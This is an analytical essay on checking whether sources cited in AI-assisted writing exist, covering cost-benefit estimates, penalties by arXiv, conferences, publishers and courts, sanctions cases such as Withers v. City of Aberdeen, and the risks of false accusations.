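An existence check can remove invented items from a model's output, reduce the number that reach readers, or reduce the damage they do. These are separate results, and only the first is easy to measure.

*From Judgments to Issues* (2026) tests a program that uses a language model to list the authorities cited in court judgments. Annotators found that 31 of the 264 citations it extracted from 50 judgments were hallucinated. A filter then removed 29 of the 31, along with 7 good ones, which cut the hallucinated share from 11.7 to 0.9 percent. The two that remained combined a year and number from the judgment with the wrong issuing authority. The filter worked well partly because it could check each citation against a complete registry, the judgment it was supposed to come from. But a lawyer using the list might have noticed the bad citations anyway,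 so the result doesn't show how much harm the filter prevented.

### When is a check worth its false alarms?

A simple formula for the expected benefit of a check is

*B* = *N f r h* − *N* (1 − *f*) *a c*

Here *N* is the number of items, *f* is the share that are invented, *r* is the share of invented items that the check catches, and *h* is the harm each caught item would have done. The second part accounts for false alarms, where *a* is their rate and *c* is the burden of dealing with each one.

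Suppose a journal receives 500 submissions a year with 40 references each, and 0.5 percent of the 20,000 references are invented. The two-stage system in *HALLMARK* would catch 99 of the 100 invented references and raise about 740 false alarms. If an editor needs ten minutes to resolve each false alarm, they would take 123 hours a year. The check would save as much time as it takes if each invented reference would otherwise have wasted about 75 minutes, for example by sending three readers on a 25-minute search. With Hallucinator's accuracy in the test by Badalova and Mayr, the journal would have about 7,800 false alarms, and each invented reference would have to waste about 15 hours for the check to make up the time.

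The harm from faulty references varies widely. Naddaf and Quill report that the dental journal only corrected its garbled reference to Guillaume Cabanac's preprint. One of the paper's authors said the error didn't affect its conclusions. By contrast, Tay describes a machine learning book that Springer Nature retracted because it couldn't verify 25 of the 46 references. Invented references do the most damage in literature reviews, where the cited papers are the evidence.

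The same formula gives a different answer for software. Suppose a team tries to install 5,000 model-suggested packages a year, and 2.5 percent of the names, or 125, are invented. The installer will reject nearly all of these, so a separate lookup saves perhaps a minute each time. The serious danger is that an attacker has registered one of the invented names. In Churilov's study, one of 2,282 invented names became a known malicious package within six months. At that rate, the team would install a malicious package about every 18 years. If each such installation cost $200,000, the expected loss would be about $11,000 a year.

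A lookup would not prevent that loss, because the malicious package is in the registry, but checking the package's age probably would. If the age check also stopped 1 percent of legitimate packages, and a programmer paid $100 an hour spent ten minutes on each, the false alarms would cost about $800 a year. The malware estimate is very rough because it depends on one package, but the age check would be worth its cost even if the estimate were ten times too high.

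### What institutions now do

On 14 May 2026, Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computing section, announced stricter penalties in a post on the social media site X. Authors would be banned for a year if a paper contained "incontrovertible evidence" that they hadn't checked a language model's output, such as hallucinated references or leftover chatbot remarks. After the ban, arXiv would accept their papers only after a peer-reviewed venue had accepted them, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026).

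Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, described a somewhat milder policy to CERN Courier (2026) in July. Suspended authors can ask for reinstatement after the year is up. Only some of them have to submit peer-reviewed work first, and the restriction typically ends after three such papers. arXiv finds suspect papers through a detection algorithm and readers' complaints. It usually holds all the authors responsible if they agreed to be listed.

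Conferences and publishers have their own penalties. The table draws on statements by ACL and GPTZero and on interviews by Naddaf and Quill. GPTZero checks references for EMNLP, a language processing conference.

| Institution | Response to an invented reference |
|---|---|
| ACL 2026 | Rejects the paper, even after accepting it; the authors can resubmit through the normal process |
| EMNLP | May reject the paper and bar its authors from the 2026 and 2027 conferences |
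| Springer Nature | Withdraws the submission |
| Sage, Taylor & Francis | May reject the paper, or ask for a revision if the conclusions are unaffected and nothing suggests wider misconduct |
| Wiley | May ask the author to clarify minor issues |
| *Review of International Political Economy* | Rejects the paper and doesn't let the authors resubmit it |

Both conferences have people confirm what the software flags before they reject anything.

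The penalties differ partly because editors disagree about what one invented reference shows about the rest of a paper. Dietterich thinks that if authors didn't check the model's output, readers can't trust anything in the paper. Chris Graf, Springer Nature's research integrity director, told Naddaf and Quill that some authors have shown that the error came from a translation tool, for example, and that the rest of the paper was sound. *Machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), a blog post about the 53 affected NeurIPS papers, raises the question of whether the conference should retract such papers or let the authors correct them, and describes the NeurIPS board as uncertain.

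Courts have mostly relied on existing rules against careless filings, but Florida added a new one. The Supreme Court of Florida's *In re* (2026) requires anyone who signs a court filing, including people without lawyers, to represent that its legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited". The rule took effect on 15 June 2026 and replaced various local orders that made people disclose their use of AI. Penalties range from a reprimand to dismissal of the case.

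Florida's rule spares judges from having to find out whether the signer used AI. It is also strict, because it lacks a qualification found in another part of the same rule, which requires signers to vouch for a filing only "to the best of" their knowledge. A careful signer could break the new part by trusting a bad database record, although the judge must hear from them before imposing a penalty and doesn't have to impose one.

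### Do fewer inventions reach readers?

Ordinary screening stops only a minority of invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8 percent of them get past arXiv's moderators. They also checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and estimated that 85.3 percent of the invented references remained. Rates were noticeably lower in the most influential tenth of journals and higher in the least influential tenth, with no clear pattern in between.

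These figures show how much gets through when nobody checks references systematically, so they are weak evidence of how well existence checks work. The second figure also covers only preprints that a journal eventually published. If journals rejected many other preprints with invented references, they stopped more than 15 percent of the total.

That would help explain a figure from Joe Shockman, who runs the citation-checking company Grounded AI. He told Naddaf and Quill that its tool flags about ten times as many problem citations in submissions as in published work. But journals reject many weak papers for other reasons, so reference checks don't account for the whole difference. Sakai and colleagues also found suspicious citations in a larger share of submissions than of accepted papers, but only about a fifth of the submissions were public, and those may not have been typical.

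The best evidence that checks can stop invented references comes from ACL. Reviewers had already spotted many nonexistent references, and the organizers had rejected the papers containing them. The final check then found more than 100 such papers among those already accepted, and without it the conference would have published them. Nobody knows how many the final check missed, and the authors could still post their papers elsewhere.

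None of these institutions seems to have published its rate of invented references before and after it began checking. The data from Zhao and colleagues end in August 2025, before arXiv announced its ban and before ACL ran its final check. Even if the rate fell later, the fall would be hard to attribute to the checks, because the models and authors' habits are also changing. A journal could get a clearer answer by screening a random half of its submissions for a year, then checking by hand the references in the papers it accepted from each half.

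There is even less evidence on whether existence checks reduce harm, and no studies seem to have measured whether they have reduced wasted research, wrong rulings or compromised computers. The recent fall in new court cases about hallucinations is encouraging, but Charlotin largely attributes it to better AI.

arXiv's ban may also be hard to enforce. Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Times Higher Education that staff would have to judge each case and answer appeals. If they pursue only a few, he said, authors will have little reason to change. Zhao and colleagues estimate that arXiv papers from August 2025 alone contained 3,353 invented references.

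### A lawsuit with invented cases on both sides

*Withers v. City of Aberdeen* shows how much damage skipping an existence check can do. Tom Withers, a lawyer, sued the Mississippi city over legal fees. The *Sanctions Order* issued by the US District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi on 8 June 2026 lists six nonexistent cases cited in the briefs, four by the city's lawyers and two by Withers's. Neither side seems to have caught the other's false citations, since all four lawyers learned about the problem from the court.

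The lawyers could easily have checked the citations. Three of the six included a volume and page in a printed reporter, so a free search on CourtListener could have raised doubts within seconds. The other three had Westlaw numbers, for which a failed free search proves little. But they also included case numbers from the federal court hearing the lawsuit, so the lawyers could have looked them up in its records. Kathryn Williams, who wrote the city's briefs, was a partner at a firm whose policy required lawyers to verify AI output. Judge Sharion Aycock found that Williams had deliberately ignored the policy. The two local lawyers who co-signed the briefs hadn't checked the citations at all.

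The city had asked for judgment without a trial, but the court couldn't rule on that request, and it canceled the trial set for March 2026. Aycock removed all four lawyers from the case, fined them a total of $8,000, and barred the two who had used AI from practicing in the district for two years. Their clients had 60 days to find new lawyers. In the formula, *h* would have to include all of this, and the fines are probably the smallest part.

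Williams argued that the briefs had stated the law correctly. Aycock called this irrelevant, agreeing with an earlier judge that finding real authority for a fake citation's claim is "a stroke of pure luck". Even if Williams was right about the law, the court had to spend time looking for cases that didn't exist.

The hearing didn't deter Kathleen Wilson, who had written Withers's brief. Wilson apologized to the court in January 2026, but in March submitted two documents with nonexistent cases and statutes to a bankruptcy court in Louisiana.

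The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended two immigration lawyers the same month that Aycock ruled. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* reports that they had tried to pass off nonexistent cases and invented quotations as typos. Vaquill AI says the penalty might have been lighter if they had admitted using AI and apologized. Most financial penalties are modest, with a median of $3,000 in the American cases involving lawyers where Charlotin's database gives an amount.

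### Who does the checking?

Authors can usually check their own references with the least effort, because they should already have read the sources. When they don't, the work passes to people who have to start from scratch. In court, it passes to the opposing lawyers, clerks and judges. In a South Dakota case in Charlotin's database, for instance, the defendants' lawyers had to point out fictitious cases and quotations in a brief by people representing themselves. Liu and colleagues cite rulings in which judges say that opposing lawyers, clerks and judges are badly placed to do this checking.

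People could end up doing more checking even if models improve. Liu and colleagues compare this to the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently leads people to use more of it. If AI makes briefs cheaper to write, people may file more of them, and each brief adds citations for someone else to check.

Journals and preprint servers have the same problem. Alison Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, told Naddaf and Quill that she had rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January because of fake references. She runs plagiarism software to find odd matches in the bibliographies, then checks the suspicious ones by hand. At arXiv, volunteers do much of the work. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that the growing number of papers held for review "puts a major strain" on them and on staff. Librarians and archivists do similar work when someone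 asks for a document that a chatbot made up.

Rules like Florida's make the writer responsible for checking that a source exists, which is sensible when the writer can do the check. But someone without a Westlaw subscription may have no way to confirm that a real unpublished case exists. They would have to leave out a useful precedent or sign a statement they can't verify.

### False accusations

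In the test by Badalova and Mayr, every tool flagged more than a quarter of the good references. An author submits a whole bibliography at once, so even a much better checker would cast suspicion on many honest people. If each of *n* good references has an independent chance *a* of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ

If honest authors each cite 40 references and the false alarm rate is 0.5 percent, about the rate of İlter's first pass, 18 percent of them would have at least one flag. At 3.7 percent, roughly the rate of *HALLMARK*'s two-stage system, 78 percent would. In practice, false alarms probably cluster among authors who cite obscure work, so fewer authors would have a flag, but some would have many. A rule that punished authors for a single unmatched reference would therefore be indefensible unless a person confirmed each flag.

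Existence checks can flag real references even in the most suspicious papers. Naddaf and Quill report that *Nature* and Grounded AI screened more than 4,000 publications from 2025, and *Nature*'s reporters then checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. They confirmed that 65 had at least one invalid reference. In 22 others, the flagged references were real. The reporters couldn't settle the remaining 13, some of which cited regional journals in languages other than English.

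Authors who cite such journals are among the most likely to be falsely accused. An article in a small Indonesian journal may be missing from the main indexes, and a reviewer abroad may not be able to search the journal's own site. Zhao and colleagues say their method can also go wrong with niche venues, heavily mathematical papers, and fields that leave titles out of references. Historians who cite archives and lawyers who cite unpublished opinions have similar problems. Nobody seems to have measured false alarm rates by language, which would be useful to do before a journal starts rejecting papers automatically.

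The penalties also fall mainly on newcomers. On arXiv, papers with invented references had senior authors who had previously published 62 percent fewer papers than senior authors of comparable papers. Many of them were presumably careless, but a year's ban or a false accusation is likely to hurt a new researcher more than an established one.

Ali and Elawady recommend that examiners check any flagged reference by hand before rejecting it. İlter, whose first audit wrongly flagged hundreds of citations, still thinks submission systems should check references automatically, but with more caution than before. A journal could also show authors the flags before deciding whether they are correct. An honest author can usually supply a link or a scan, which takes far less work than an editor's search. The risk is that a dishonest author who sees the flag could replace an invented reference with a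 real but irrelevant one.

### Do errors shift from invented sources to real ones?

Existence checks could leave readers with unsupported claims if writers respond by deleting fake citations but keeping the claims attached to them. Lawyers did something similar in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, according to Vaquill AI. They deleted fake cases from a filing but kept the legal statements the cases had supposedly supported, and the Oregon court called this a coverup. The corrected filing would have done better on an existence check, although its claims had no more support than before.

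Some judges think a wider shift is already happening. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a February 2026 opinion from the Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, that says the problem now often involves "false quotes or statements of law attributed to real cases". Academic search tools that cite only papers they have retrieved could have the same effect.

Charlotin's categories offer a partial test. The 50 decisions dated 9 to 23 January 2026 break down as follows.

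| Type of error | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Only fabricated material | 26 |
| Fabricated material, plus false quotations or misrepresented sources | 21 |
| False quotations or misrepresented sources, but nothing fabricated | 3 |

Invented material still appeared in 94 percent of the decisions, so misused sources hadn't replaced it. Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) also found that fabricated citations were the most common type up to December 2025. But nearly half of the 50 decisions involved an error that a lookup can't detect. Two weeks of decisions can't show a trend, and many of the filings were probably months old by the time the courts ruled.

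A longer series would still be hard to interpret, because courts notice some errors more easily than others. Suppose filings contain 100 invented cases and 100 misused ones, and courts catch 80 of the invented cases but only 20 of the misused ones. The database would show four times as many invented cases, even though the filings contained equal numbers. Better tools for checking quotations could make misuse appear to rise when only detection had improved. Misuse could also appear to fall if lawyers removed the invented cases, because a judge who finds an invented case may go on to read the other sources closely.

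The database also doesn't label every error found. In *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, Charlotin's own checking program found at least two hallucinations and several misrepresentations that the court hadn't identified, but the entry lists only one fabricated case.

A shift from invented sources to misused ones would require more misused sources per filing. A growing share of misuse wouldn't prove such a shift, even with perfect detection. If invented cases fell from 100 to 40 while misused ones stayed at 50, misuse would rise from a third of all errors to more than half. But total errors would fall from 150 to 90, and existence checks would have done some good.

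Science shows signs of a related problem. Zhao and colleagues found that invented references tend to credit researchers who are already prominent. The real references in the same papers do too, perhaps because a model also suggested many of them. Removing the invented references would leave that bias in place.

Researchers could test for a shift directly by taking a random sample of court filings from each year, including those nobody had complained about. They would check whether every cited case existed, then read a fixed number of the real ones to see whether they supported the claims they were cited for. The briefs that Liu and colleagues collected from 2012 to 2021 could serve as the pre-ChatGPT baseline.
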